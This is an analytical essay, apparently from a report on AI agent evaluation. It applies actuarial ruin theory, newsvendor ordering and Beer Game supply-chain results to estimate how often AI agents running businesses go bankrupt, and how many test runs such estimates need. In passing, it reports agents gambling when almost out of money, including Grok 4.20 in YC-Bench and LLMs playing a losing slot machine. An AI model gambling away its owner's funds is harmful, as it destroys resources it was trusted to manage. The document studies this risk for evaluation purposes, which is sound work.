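The figures so far are for ultimate ruin, but an agent's owner may care more about the next year. When losses are exponential and arrive at a constant average rate, mathematicians have long known the full distribution of the time of ruin, as *On the ruin time distribution for a Sparre Andersen process* (2007) notes. Applied to the example, it gives these results:

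| Mean loss | Ruin within a year | Ruin ever | Average time to ruin, among runs that end in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 3.7% | 6.6% | 440 days |
| $45 | 11% | 30% | 990 days |

The agent with the larger losses is about three times as likely to fail within a year and 4.5 times as likely to fail eventually. Its failures tend to come later because its cash is nearly as likely to stay roughly flat for years as to grow. A one-year test therefore understates how much more likely it is to fail eventually.

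Chen notes that, for a given safety loading, the ultimate ruin probability doesn't depend on how often losses arrive. If an agent does twice as much business, with twice the income and twice as many losses, its chance of ever failing stays at 6.6%. But its risk of failing within one year rises to the slower agent's risk of failing within two. This matters when comparing agents that trade at different speeds.

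The probability of ultimate ruin also stays below 100% only because the model assumes the owner never withdraws money. The agent's cash grows by $1 a day on average, so after a few good years it has enough to survive most losses. If the owner withdraws everything above $500 at the end of each month, the agent never builds up that reserve and is certain to be ruined eventually, as an insurer is under de Finetti's dividend rule. For a business that pays out its profits, only the finite-horizon probability of ruin is useful.

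### When one loss is enough

Lundberg's bound requires E[*e*^(*RX*)] to be finite for some positive *R*. With heavy-tailed losses, it is infinite for every positive *R* because the probability of a loss falls more slowly than exponentially as the loss grows. The equation for *R* then has no positive solution, so there is no exponential bound.

Actuaries usually model losses that are occasionally enormous with subexponential distributions. When two independent losses from such a distribution add up to something enormous, it is almost always because one of them was enormous on its own. An agent with a lot of capital that faces subexponential losses therefore typically fails because of a single loss, which may come soon after an ordinary week, whereas exponential losses typically cause ruin through a run of losses that are more frequent and somewhat larger than usual. *Ruin Probabilities for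 Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* (2021) lists earthquakes, storms and terrorist attacks among the events actuaries model this way, and also mentions car insurance claims.

For large starting capital, *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) gives the approximation that replaces Lundberg's:

ruin probability ≈ λ/(*c* − λμ) × ∫ P(*X* > *z*) d*z*, with the integral running from *u* to infinity

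Suppose the example agent's losses still average $40, but the chance of a loss above *x* dollars is (80/(80 + *x*))³. About one loss in 380 now exceeds $500. With exponential losses it would be one in 268,000. At $5,000 of capital, the approximation puts the ruin probability at about 1 in 1,000, and at $10,000 it is about 1 in 4,000. So doubling the capital makes ruin roughly four times less likely. With exponential losses, the same extra $5,000 would make it 72 billion times less likely. (At $500 the approximation is too low to be useful, because ordinary runs of bad luck still cause many of the failures.)

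Heavy-tailed losses can also look harmless in a short record. The median loss in this example is $21, compared with $28 for exponential losses, so most weeks would seem slightly better.

Whether an agent's losses are heavy-tailed depends largely on what it can do. An agent that runs a vending machine and refunds one customer at a time can lose only a few dollars at once. If the same agent can sign contracts, order any quantity or give refunds in bulk, a single mistake could lose many times the usual amount. A cap on each transaction would remove most of this tail, provided the agent can't repeat the same mistake many times in quick succession.

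### Does an agent's business fit?

An insurer has steady income and occasional losses, while a startup with a monthly payroll has steady costs and occasional income from contracts. Actuaries call the startup's case the dual model, and a similar argument gives its ruin probability as exactly *e*^(−*Ru*), though with a different equation for *R*. For an agent that pays $5 a day and receives a payment every ten days on average, with exponentially distributed amounts averaging $60, *R* is 0.0033. Its average profit is $1 a day, the same as in the original example, but if it starts with $500, its ultimate ruin probability is 19% instead of 6.6%. An evaluator therefore has to decide which model fits the agent before calculating.

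The model's most troublesome assumption is that losses don't depend on what the agent does. An insurer can't cause a hailstorm, but an agent chooses its orders, prices and customers. The model also assumes that an agent with $50 left faces the same losses as one with $5,000. Real agents may become more careful when money is short, or they may gamble, as Grok 4.20 did in YC-Bench when it had almost run out of money.

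*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) reports how often language models went bankrupt playing a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so each dollar bet lost ten cents on average. When the models could choose the size of their bets, four of them went bankrupt in 11.5% of games with the plainest prompt and in 59.0% with a prompt that contained five extra pieces of information or instruction. The machine's odds were the same throughout, so the difference must have come from how the models played. Two of the five additions stated the payout and the chance of winning, which is enough to work out that the game loses money. Among prompts of equal length, those with both facts were associated with fewer bankruptcies, but many models given both still went bankrupt.

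λ and μ therefore describe an agent, its prompt and its setting together, and a log of losses from one prompt may be of little use for another. *Belief at Risk* (2026) builds this dependence into the mathematics. It models an agent that chooses actions based on uncertain beliefs about a hidden state of the world, with losses that depend on the action chosen, and measures the tail of those losses. This is closer to how agents work, but it requires a model of the agent's decisions, which is much harder to get than four averages. The case study used daily share returns, so it is still unclear how well the method would work for an agent running a shop.

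Losses can also arrive together. A bad supplier may spoil several deliveries in the same week, and an agent that misunderstands a refund policy will repeat the error with every customer until something corrects it. If the example agent's losses come in pairs but half as often, it still loses $4 a day on average, but Lundberg's bound rises from 8.2% to 18%. With groups of five, at the same average loss, the bound rises to 42%.

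Losses may cluster more when the customers, lenders and suppliers are AI agents too. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated financial systems in which language-model agents could withdraw from an arrangement with a bank, a borrower or a founder. These systems could collapse even though each agent was trying to protect itself, and this happened with models from several families. An agent in the position of the bank, borrower or founder would lose most of its funding at once, an event that has almost no probability in a model that assumes independent losses. The problem is worse still when an opponent deliberately times the losses.

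### When conditions change

Loss rates can change because of seasons, new competitors or an update to the underlying model. *Exponential bounds of ruin probabilities for non-homogeneous risk models* (2020) proves versions of Lundberg's bound for loss rates that vary over time, under extra conditions.

But *Insurance Risk Models in a Heterogeneous Time-Dependent Population* (Guérin, Mandjes and colleagues, 2026) shows that a bound based on long-run averages can fail. It models an insurer whose customers fall into two groups, such as infected and healthy people, with the mix changing as a disease spreads. In one example, both groups were equally profitable on average, but results for the healthy group fluctuated twice as much. The long-run mix was half and half, which gives an adjustment coefficient of 0.16. When the insurer started with only 20% infected, its mix was more volatile than it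 would be later, and its ruin probability was above *e*^(−0.16*u*) at every level of capital *u*. When it started with 70% infected, its ruin probability was below that bound.

Guérin and colleagues call this a limitation of the classical bounds, which usually hold under very broad conditions. The error in their example is probably small in practice. Their simulated ruin curves at first glance appeared to obey the bound, and for large capital the probability of ruin still falls at the rate of 0.16. The mix also settled quickly. A business that takes longer to settle would spend more of its starting capital getting through the risky early period, so the error could be much larger. That seems relevant to AI agents, whose first weeks, with no customers and untested suppliers, may well be their most dangerous.

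They also prove a weaker bound that does hold, using the worst mix the insurer ever meets. In the example with 20% infected, the worst mix is the starting one, and the coefficient drops to 0.077. With 20 units of capital, the classical formula gives a 4% probability of ruin and the weaker bound gives 21%. The weaker bound is loose, and it requires the business to be profitable on average even in its worst conditions.

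The same idea applies to the $500 agent. Suppose its losses are always exponentially distributed, but their mean moves between $35 and $45. Lundberg's formula gives 8.2% for the middle value of $40 and 33% for the worst value of $45. The 33% bound holds in whatever order the good and bad periods come, even if the agent's own decisions determine which period it is in, because *e*^(−*R* × cash) never rises on average at any step. But calculating this bound requires knowing the worst losses that any of the agent's decisions could bring. If one available decision makes the business unprofitable and the agent might keep making it, this method gives no bound.

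### Setting capital from a record of losses

The calculations above assume the inputs are known, but an evaluator has to estimate them from the agent's record, and the example agent has only about 36 losses in a year. Exponential losses vary so much that the average of 36 losses is typically off by about $6.60. An evaluator therefore can't reliably tell from one year's record whether the mean loss is $40 or $45, and so whether the probability of ruin is 6.6% or 30%.

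The obvious way to choose a safe amount of capital is to estimate *R* from the record and put it in Lundberg's formula, which gives ln(1/δ)/*R* for a target ruin probability δ. The target might be 1%. *M8 Ruin Models* (Chen, 2026) says regulators may want insurers to stay solvent over a set period with a probability of, say, 99%. With a 1% target and a true *R* of 0.005, the agent needs $921.

Henkes, van Parys and Zwart (2026) proved in *Decision-Centric Large Deviations for Data-Driven Capital Buffers in Ruin Models* that this plug-in method misses its target when the tolerated ruin probability is very small compared with the amount of data. A lucky record, with slightly fewer or smaller losses than normal, makes *R* look too high, so the agent gets too little capital. Small amounts of luck are common, and they raise the later risk of ruin by more than their rarity offsets. In a simulated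 test with 50 observations, the plug-in rule fell short of the intended safety level, while a rule designed to allow for lucky records came close to it. The problem goes away if the target stays fixed as the record grows.

One of their worked cases has the same form as the $500 example, with exponential losses and exponentially distributed income between them. Their formula gives the capital needed for a 1% target if the record shows a mean loss of $40 and a mean income of $50 between losses:

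| Losses in the record | Capital needed |
|---|---|
| 370 or fewer | no finite amount is enough |
| 371 | $1,803 |
| 500 | $1,226 |
| 1,000 | $1,029 |
| Distribution known exactly | $921 |

At one loss every ten days, 371 losses take about ten years. With a smaller record, the evaluator can't rule out with enough confidence that the business makes no profit, in which case no amount of capital would save it. These thresholds come from large-sample theory, so 371 is only a rough guide. The safety guarantee is also an average over the records the evaluator might have collected, so an evaluator whose record happens to look better than the business really is has less protection than the target implies. A wider profit margin greatly reduces the number of losses needed. If the mean loss in the record were $20, about 23 would be enough.

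The calculation still assumes that losses are exponentially distributed. Henkes and colleagues also tried a much weaker assumption, that *R* is at least some known minimum. The safe amount of capital was then the amount needed at that minimum, however good the record looked, because no record can rule out a tiny chance of a huge loss that it happens not to include. Adding a second assumption that limits very large losses fixed this.

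Suppose one in 1,000 of the example agent's losses is a $5,000 mistake. A record of 371 losses would have a 69% chance of containing no such mistake, but the agent would have a 3.6% chance of making one in its first year. That risk roughly doubles its one-year ruin probability. The limit on large losses therefore has to come from outside the record, such as from a spending cap that the agent can't override.

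### What the calculation is good for

Suppose two agents each complete five one-year runs, and their true mean losses are $40 and $45. The first has an 83% chance of no bankruptcies in its five runs and the second has a 56% chance, so both could easily finish without one. But each set of runs also contains about 180 losses, which is enough to estimate the mean loss to within about $3. Comparing these estimates gives only moderate evidence that the agents differ, but it is much more informative than comparing two bankruptcy counts of zero. An evaluator can do this with existing logs, without more runs.

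The calculation is also a quick way to decide what to test. If doubling the assumed loss rate barely changes the answer, the evaluator can test something else instead. If a 10% change in the mean loss moves the ruin probability from 7% to over 20%, as it does here, the agent's margin is too thin for any estimate to be trusted to the nearest few per cent. The evaluator should then report a range, perhaps 5% to 30%, which may be enough to turn down a deployment but not to approve one that requires a ruin probability of at most 1%.

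Certifying a 1% probability of ruin would require evidence about very large losses and about how the agent behaves when it is nearly out of money. Even a large number of successful runs provides little of this evidence. An agent that never dropped below $400 in testing might order sensibly with $60 left, or it might spend all $60 on one risky delivery. Finding out requires starting some test runs with a balance that low.

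## How ordering and stock decisions create ruin

Unlike an insurer, a shop controls the size of many of its losses, because each order sets the most it can lose if the stock doesn't sell. The usual rule is to order the amount that maximises average profit, but this can make ruin fairly likely when the shop has little cash.

### The newsvendor problem

A newspaper seller has to decide each morning how many papers to buy, without knowing how many people will want one, and unsold papers are worthless by evening. Researchers call this the newsvendor problem. Suppose each unit costs *c* and sells for *p*. One more unit is worth ordering as long as *p* times the chance of selling it is more than *c*. The best order is therefore the smallest one for which the chance that demand doesn't exceed it reaches

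(*p* − *c*) / *p*

This is the critical ratio. A high margin justifies a large order, because an unsold unit costs little compared with a missed sale.

Suppose an agent has $100, buys units at $4 and sells them at $6, and pays the supplier after the selling period. Demand is 20 units with probability 0.1, 60 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.4. The critical ratio is 1/3. Demand is at most 20 with probability 0.1 and at most 60 with probability 0.6, so the best order is 60.

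| Order | Profit if demand is 20 | If 60 | If 100 | Mean profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $40 | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| 40 | −$40 | $80 | $80 | $68 |
| 60 | −$120 | $120 | $120 | $96 |
| 100 | −$280 | −$40 | $200 | $32 |

The critical ratio depends on price and cost but not on the agent's cash, so it leads to the same order whether the agent has $100 or $100,000. If the agent has only $100 and orders 60 units, a single bad cycle ruins it.

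### The chance of ruin over many cycles

If the agent places the same order every cycle, its cash follows a random walk. *Gambler's ruin probability* (Katriel, 2012) gives a general formula for the chance that such a walk ends in ruin. Both orders here are simple enough to work out that chance by hand.

With an order of 60, cash goes up by $120 with a chance of 0.9 and down by $120 with a chance of 0.1. Let *z* be the chance that cash ever falls $120 below its present level. Either it falls at once, or it first rises and then has to fall two steps, which has a chance of *z*². So

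*z* = 0.1 + 0.9*z*²

The solutions are 1 and 1/9, and the smaller one applies because the business is profitable on average. One step down from $100 is below zero, so the ruin probability is 1/9, or about 11%.

With an order of 40, cash goes up by $80 or down by $40. Now let *z* be the chance that cash ever falls $40 below its present level. After a rise of $80 it has to fall three steps, so

*z* = 0.1 + 0.9*z*³

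Dividing out the solution *z* = 1 leaves 0.9*z*² + 0.9*z* − 0.1 = 0, which gives *z* = 0.101. The agent has to fall three steps to reach ruin, from $100 to $60, $20 and then minus $20, so the ruin probability is *z*³, or about 0.1%.

Ordering 40 instead of 60 therefore lowers mean profit by $28 a cycle, or 29%, and makes ruin about 108 times less likely. Ordering 60 still has the higher mean profit over any number of cycles, even after subtracting what ruined agents fail to earn. Over 24 cycles, the expected profit is about $2,060 with orders of 60 and $1,630 with orders of 40. Unlike in the earlier example of agents A and B, a longer horizon does not reverse the ranking, because ten of the eleven percentage points of ruin risk come in the first cycle, and an agent that survives it soon has enough cash to absorb a loss.

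The agent can also vary the size of its orders. At least 20 units always sell, so an order of *q* units can lose at most 4*q* − 120 dollars. If the agent never risks more than the cash it has, it can order up to 30 units plus one for every $4 in the bank, with a maximum of 60.

| Ordering rule | Ultimate ruin probability | Expected profit over 24 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Always 60 | 11% | $2,060 |
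| Always 40 | 0.1% | $1,630 |
| Up to 60, but never risk more than the cash available | 0 | $2,290 |

Under the third rule, the first order is 55. If that cycle goes well, the agent has $210 and can order 60. The conflict between profit and survival almost disappears, because the agent only needs to be cautious while cash is short. An evaluator should therefore check whether an agent orders less when its balance falls. But the rule relies on knowing the worst possible demand. If demand could be zero, an order of 55 could lose $220.

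Small changes in starting capital also matter more here than in the insurance example, where each loss was small compared with the agent's cash. If an agent that always orders 60 starts with $120 instead of $100, it survives its first loss with exactly $0, and its ruin probability drops from 11% to 1.2%.

### Credit, overheads and too much caution

Ruin is possible in this example only because the supplier gives credit. If the agent had to pay in advance, its $100 would buy 25 units. Even the worst demand would then bring in $120, so the agent could never lose money. Its mean profit in the first cycle would be $47, about half of what it can make with credit.

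Paying in advance protects a shop much less once it has rent or wages to cover. *A dynamic ordering policy for a stochastic inventory problem with cash constraints* (2019) models a retailer whose cash must cover its order and overheads in every period. Overheads also make small orders dangerous. If the $100 agent had to pay $50 a cycle in rent, the "safe" order of 20 would lose $10 every time, and the business would fail in the eleventh cycle.

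*Should Start-up Companies Be Cautious?* studies how many components a manufacturer should buy to maximise its chance of long-term survival. The best policy is to buy fewer than an established company would, without being too conservative. The right amount of caution doesn't consistently rise or fall with capital, so a simple rule such as "order more as cash grows" can be wrong at some levels of cash.

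### How language models choose orders

In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave three older models the newsvendor problem. Each product sold for 12 francs and cost either 3 or 9, and demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. The models placed 15 orders in a row, with feedback after each, and the researchers repeated each condition ten times. The human figures come from an earlier experiment.

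| Decision-maker | Mean order at high margin (best: 225) | Mean order at low margin (best: 75) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |
| Humans | 177 | 134 |

All of them ordered too close to the average demand of 150. At the high margin this mistake costs little, because an order of 182 still earns about 96% of the best possible mean profit. At the low margin, any order above about 150 loses money on average. Ordering 175 every round would lose about 84 francs a round, while the best order would earn 114. The mean orders of all three models were above the break-even point, while the human mean order would have earned about 46 francs a round. A business that placed the models' mean orders at the low margin would eventually fail, however much capital it started with.

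Liu and colleagues found that the bias persisted when the prompt included the formula for the best order, but that it depended on the pattern of demand. With a skewed distribution in which the best low-margin order was 135, GPT-4o's orders averaged 139. Newer models may do much better, but the test is easy to repeat. An evaluator should include products with thin margins, where this mistake can cause ruin.

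### Stock on the way

Most shops also have to order before they know how the last order sold, because deliveries take time. They need to track the inventory position, which *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) defines as stock on hand plus stock ordered but not yet delivered. Under a common rule, called a base-stock policy, a shop orders just enough to bring this total up to a target.

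Suppose a shop sells 20 units a week, deliveries take three weeks, and the target is 80 units. The shop has 20 units on the shelf and 40 on the way, so it should order 20. An agent that counts only the units on the shelf orders 60. The shelf still holds 20 units in each of the next two weeks, because the large orders haven't arrived yet, so the agent orders 60 each time. It has then ordered 180 units instead of 60 and, at $4 each, owes $720 instead of $240.

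Even a well-run shop has a lot of cash tied up this way. If the supplier wants payment with the order, the target of 80 units ties up $320 at $4 a unit. If weekly sales double, so does the target, and the shop must find another $320 before the extra sales bring in any money. That is eight weeks of its old earnings at a profit of $2 a unit. A growing, profitable shop can therefore run out of cash, and so can one with plenty of stock, as happened to three of the RetailBench supermarkets that closed with a positive net worth.

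*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,320 ordering problems, some with long delivery times or shipments that never arrived. The models had trouble tracking stock in transit and sometimes mistook random noise for a change in demand, but they were better than a standard formula at noticing real changes in demand and lost shipments. The average scores were 0.445 for the formula alone, 0.494 for Gemini 3 Flash alone, and 0.538 for Gemini with the formula's recommendation.

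Both kinds of error could ruin a shop. An agent that forgets about stock in transit buys too much, while one that keeps counting a lost shipment stops reordering and runs out of stock while still owing rent. The benchmark scores profit and has no bank balance, so it doesn't measure how often either error would cause ruin. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) found that passing the ordering problem to a mathematical solver saved 26.8% with short delivery times and 33.8% with long ones, which also suggests that delays make the task harder for language models.

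### Four agents in a supply chain

The Beer Game is a classroom exercise from the 1960s in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory pass orders up a supply chain and beer down it. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced the four players with AI agents. Once a week, each agent decides only how many cases to order from the next firm up. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the delivery takes two more. Only the retailer sees customer demand. Each firm pays 0.50 a week for every case it holds and 1.00 a week for every case it owes its customer.

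Each model ran all four firms for 25 weeks, and Long and colleagues repeated the game 30 times with identical demand, prompts and rules.

| Model | Mean total cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation, as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

The worst run cost about twice the mean for every model, even though the market was the same in every run. Costs also rose faster than the length of the game. Making the game a quarter longer raised GPT-5 mini's mean cost by 83% from its 20-week average of 2,142, so a short test would have missed much of the damage.

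Human players have bad runs too, and theirs may be worse. Long and colleagues compared the agents with student teams, whose 25-week games cost more than 6,000 on average. That average excludes a team whose cost of 79,879 was treated as an anomaly. Including it raises the human mean to about 17,000. Three of the seven student teams did worse than the worst run of any of these models. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also found much lower order variance in teams of language models than in human teams. The agents' instability is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that people would be safer.

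### Agent bullwhip

In an ordinary supply chain, small changes in customer demand cause larger and larger swings in orders further from the customer, which is called the bullwhip effect. *AIM-Bench* (2025) measures it as the variability at one stage divided by the variability at the next stage closer to the customer, so a value above 1 means the swings are growing.

Long and colleagues describe a second effect, which they call agent bullwhip. An AI agent's decisions differ between repeated identical runs, and these differences grow either with a firm's distance from the customer along the supply chain or from week to week at the same firm. They measure the differences as the variance, across the 30 runs, of one firm's order in one week, such as the distributor's order in week 15. Both kinds of growth occurred with Qwen-3 4B. In week 15 the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, but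 the spread was wider at the wholesaler and widest at the distributor and factory.

Differences between runs spread because each order changes what other firms see. If the wholesaler orders 30 cases in one run and 10 in another, the distributor starts the next week with different levels of stock and unfilled orders, and then makes a different decision.

Ordinary variation in demand can also make orders vary, so Long and colleagues split the variance of an order *q* into two parts:

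Var(*q*) = Var(E[*q* | *D*]) + E[Var(*q* | *D*)]

*D* is the whole sequence of customer demand, and E stands for an average. The first term measures how much the average order changes when demand changes. The second measures how much orders vary when demand is the same. For example, suppose demand is equally likely to be low or high, and an agent orders 40 cases on average when it is low and 60 when it is high, with a standard deviation of 20 in either case. Demand then contributes 100 to the variance, and the agent's own inconsistency contributes 400, or 80% of the total.

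An evaluator can estimate both parts from the design recommended earlier, with several seeds and a few repeats on each.

Long and colleagues also ran games in which customers wanted exactly four cases every week, to isolate the effect of the agents' decisions. The agents' orders still differed between runs, and these differences still grew along the supply chain and over time.

Their mathematical model gives an idea of how fast this growth can be. Each firm forecasts demand by giving a weight λ to the latest order it received and 1 − λ to its previous forecast. It then tries to hold θ weeks' worth of stock, including stock on the way, with a random error each week. At every step up the chain, the variance that arrives from below grows on average by a factor of at least

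Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. If all four firms make random errors of the same size, the variance at the factory is at least 28 times the variance at the retailer. Giving less weight to the latest order narrows this gap, but even with λ = 0.05 the factory's variance is at least six times the retailer's. The model is simplified and allows negative orders, so these figures are only illustrative.

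### Why voting did not help

People often try to make a language model more consistent by asking it the same question many times and taking the most common answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 samples for every order. Neither sample size reduced the variation between runs, and taking the median instead gave similar results.

They conclude that the model lacks a stable ordering policy. It overreacts to unfilled orders and ignores stock in transit, and drawing more samples repeats the same faulty reasoning. This explains why voting doesn't improve the orders, but if every sample makes the same mistake, the runs should be similar. They could still differ if the samples are often almost evenly split between two orders. Suppose 52% of samples favour ordering 40 cases and 48% favour ordering none. A majority vote of 100 samples would then choose 40 cases only about two-thirds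 of the time. One such week is enough to make two runs diverge, and the supply chain then amplifies the difference.

### Budget limits and further training

Long and colleagues then tried two ways to change the policy itself. The simpler was a budget that capped each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand, which stops an agent from placing a huge order in response to a shortage. The other was reinforcement learning, in which the model played groups of games and training made its decisions more likely if they led to lower costs than the same firm's decisions in the same week of other games. All four firms shared one model, which learned from all their experience. The model trained on randomly generated demand and was tested on the standard game.

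| Qwen-3 4B, 25 weeks | Mean cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation, as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Budget limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Shared training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The budget limit cut the mean cost by 22% and the cost of the worst run by 45%. Training cut them by 40% and 52%. The two methods did almost equally well on the worst run, but an evaluator who compared only the means would rate training as nearly twice as effective. Each worst-run figure comes from a single run, so the small difference between them could easily be chance. Adding the budget limit to the trained model helped only a little more.

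The budget limit also reduced mean costs in 20-week games, by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. But the limit was based on the true total demand, which a real business doesn't know in advance. A business could therefore set a limit too loose to have any effect, or so tight that the agent couldn't respond to a real rise in demand.

Training a separate model for each firm on its own costs gave worse results than no training. Long and colleagues take this as evidence that training needs information about costs across the whole chain, but their best version of shared training also scored each firm on its own costs. The benefit seems to have come mainly from training one model on all four positions, which would be hard to arrange if the firms were competitors.

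Sharing current customer demand with the agents lowered GPT-5 mini's mean cost by 18%. But telling agents about their stock in transit brought little benefit and often made the bullwhip effect worse, so an agent can fail to use the right figure properly even when it is in the prompt.

Another option is to have a model write the ordering rule in advance and let ordinary software apply it. *SabreAgent* (2026) does this and scores 0.631 on Baek and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 0.538 for the best earlier method, though it also uses a different model, which may explain part of the improvement. A fixed rule without random steps always gives the same order in the same situation, so the agent adds no variance once the rule is in place, but any flaw in the rule is present in every run.

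### From high costs to bankruptcy

The Beer Game results don't include a probability of ruin, because the firms have no bank accounts and a run continues however much it costs. We can roughly estimate one from the published figures if we treat the chain as having failed once its total cost passes 8,000. GPT-5 mini's worst run passed that threshold, and the mean and standard deviation of its 30 runs imply that at most four did. None of Qwen-3 4B's runs came close. With a threshold of 2,500, at least one of Qwen's runs would also have failed, but none of the runs with the budget limit or the trained model would have.

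The conversion is crude because the cost of an unfilled order is a penalty in the game and doesn't always mean that cash leaves the business. The total also combines four firms, and one could fail while the other three do well.

The choice of models also limits these findings. GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick are well behind the current best models, and Qwen-3 4B, the only model that Long and colleagues trained, is small enough to run on a laptop. Stronger models may order more consistently, but the smallest of the three was the most reliable, so the results don't show a simple link with size.

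Turning the game into a test of ruin would mostly require extra bookkeeping. Each firm would need starting capital, a price for the beer, and a due date for paying its supplier. The evaluator could then record which firm fails first and when. If orders vary as they did in these runs, the distributor and the factory would probably need the most capital, even though customer demand reaches them only through other agents' orders.

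## Estimating a bankruptcy rate from a few runs

Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 each survived all three of their runs in CEO-Bench. They may be very safe, but an agent that goes bankrupt in half its runs would still have a one in eight chance of surviving three in a row.

### What a clean record supports

Let *p* be the ruin probability. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no ruin in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest ruin probability that a clean record leaves plausible:

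*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If none of three runs ends in bankruptcy, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the probability of ruin is 63%, because an agent with any higher probability would have less than a 5% chance of surviving all three. The true probability may be far lower, but three runs are too few to show that. For 30 or more runs without a bankruptcy, the limit is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs.

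The table prices clean records of different lengths at the cost of a model's best run in *CEO-Bench*, which was $67.09 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and $348.49 for Claude Opus 4.8. (Claude Opus 4.8 has already gone bankrupt once, so its column only illustrates the price.)

| Runs, none ending in ruin | Upper limit on the ruin probability | Cost at Gemini 3.5 Flash's price | Cost at Claude Opus 4.8's price |
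|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | $201 | $1,045 |
| 5 | 45% | $335 | $1,742 |
| 30 | 9.5% | $2,013 | $10,455 |
| 100 | 3.0% | $6,709 | $34,849 |
| 299 | 1.0% | $20,060 | $104,199 |

Spending $20,000 is reasonable for a company about to give an agent $1 million, but it is 40 times the starting capital of a simulated vending machine. Methods designed for rare events can sometimes estimate the bankruptcy rate with fewer runs.

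An agent's true ruin probability also has to be well below 1% for it to have a good chance of passing. An agent with a ruin probability of 0.5% would complete 299 runs without a ruin only 22% of the time. An evaluator who wants to allow one ruin needs 473 runs, and has to choose that number before starting, because adding runs until the result looks good will pass risky agents too often.

Short records that include failures are just as imprecise. One bankruptcy in three runs, as for Claude Fable 5, gives a 95% interval from 1% to 91%. Two in three, as for GPT-5.6 Sol, gives 9% to 99%. Even if one model goes bankrupt in all three of its runs and another in none, that is weak evidence that their risks differ. If the two models are equally risky and three of their six runs fail, there is a 1 in 10 chance that all three failures belong to the same model. With five runs each and five failures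 in total, that chance falls to 1 in 126.

Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 62 runs of each agent if their ruin probabilities are 10% and 30%, and about 435 if they are 5% and 10%.

Coding benchmarks seem to need far fewer runs, but each run covers many tasks, while a run of a business provides only one result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at 500 coding tasks, running each setup ten times. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites that paper's estimate that detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about 9 runs, and a gain of one point about 36. Nine of those runs provide 4,500 results, because each contains 500 tasks.

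### Which randomness the interval covers

The formula assumes that every run is a new draw of everything that will vary in real use. CEO-Bench's runs all used the same seed, so its 63% limit applies to only one market. Fan and colleagues' benchmark also runs each model five times in one fixed world, although the wording of suppliers' messages varies.

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) did the opposite, adding new random noise in each trial to its simulated lending company, which *Procedural Graphs* also uses. Its five trials per model therefore include both market and agent randomness, but a failed trial alone doesn't show which caused the failure.

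An agent's results can still vary between runs when the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, is set to zero. At that setting, Bjarnason and colleagues found that success rates had standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points in some setups. Small differences in how the computer carries out the calculations can change a word, and runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text.

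Their results also show that an evaluator learns less from repeating a task than from trying a new one. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only 0.5% of them in all five attempts and 88% in at least one. The actual figures were 15.5% and 52.9%. Some tasks were easy for this agent and others nearly impossible, so a second attempt often repeated the first result. Simulated markets may well be similar, with some seeds ruining almost every run and others almost none.

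When *m* runs share each seed, a rough way to allow for this is to divide the total number of runs by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *ρ* is the correlation between two runs on the same seed. In CEO Arena, Yan and colleagues gave each agent 24 results, from eight line-ups of competing companies on each of three seeds. GPT-6 Astra had no bankruptcies. If the 24 results were independent, the upper limit would be 12%. In the earlier example of calm and harsh markets, where an agent's ruin probability is 10% or 50%, *ρ* is 0.19. With that correlation, the 24 results are worth about ten independent ones and the limit is about 25%. If the seed decided everything, they would be worth only three, and the limit would be back at 63%.

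A design is crossed when every agent runs on every seed. Repeating each combination then separates the two kinds of randomness. Yan and colleagues repeated all nine of their line-ups on one seed two more times. The ranking of the agents by average score stayed the same, but Qwen 3.8 Max's average changed between profit and loss. Since the market was the same, the agents' own choices must have caused the change. (These include the choices of its competitors, which were also AI agents.)

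To calculate an interval from a crossed design, the evaluator can resample whole seeds, keeping all the runs on a seed together, and see how much the estimated ruin probability varies. Resampling individual runs would make the interval too narrow. The method needs a reasonable number of seeds, and it fails when no run ends in ruin, because every resample then has a ruin rate of zero and the interval is 0% to 0%. In that case the upper limit formula is better, with the number of runs reduced to account for shared seeds.

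### Giving two agents the same seeds

When two agents meet the same markets, some of the luck cancels out in the difference between them. If their results have variances σ_A² and σ_B² and correlation *ρ* across *n* shared seeds, the variance of the difference between their averages is

(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2*ρ*σ_Aσ_B) / *n*

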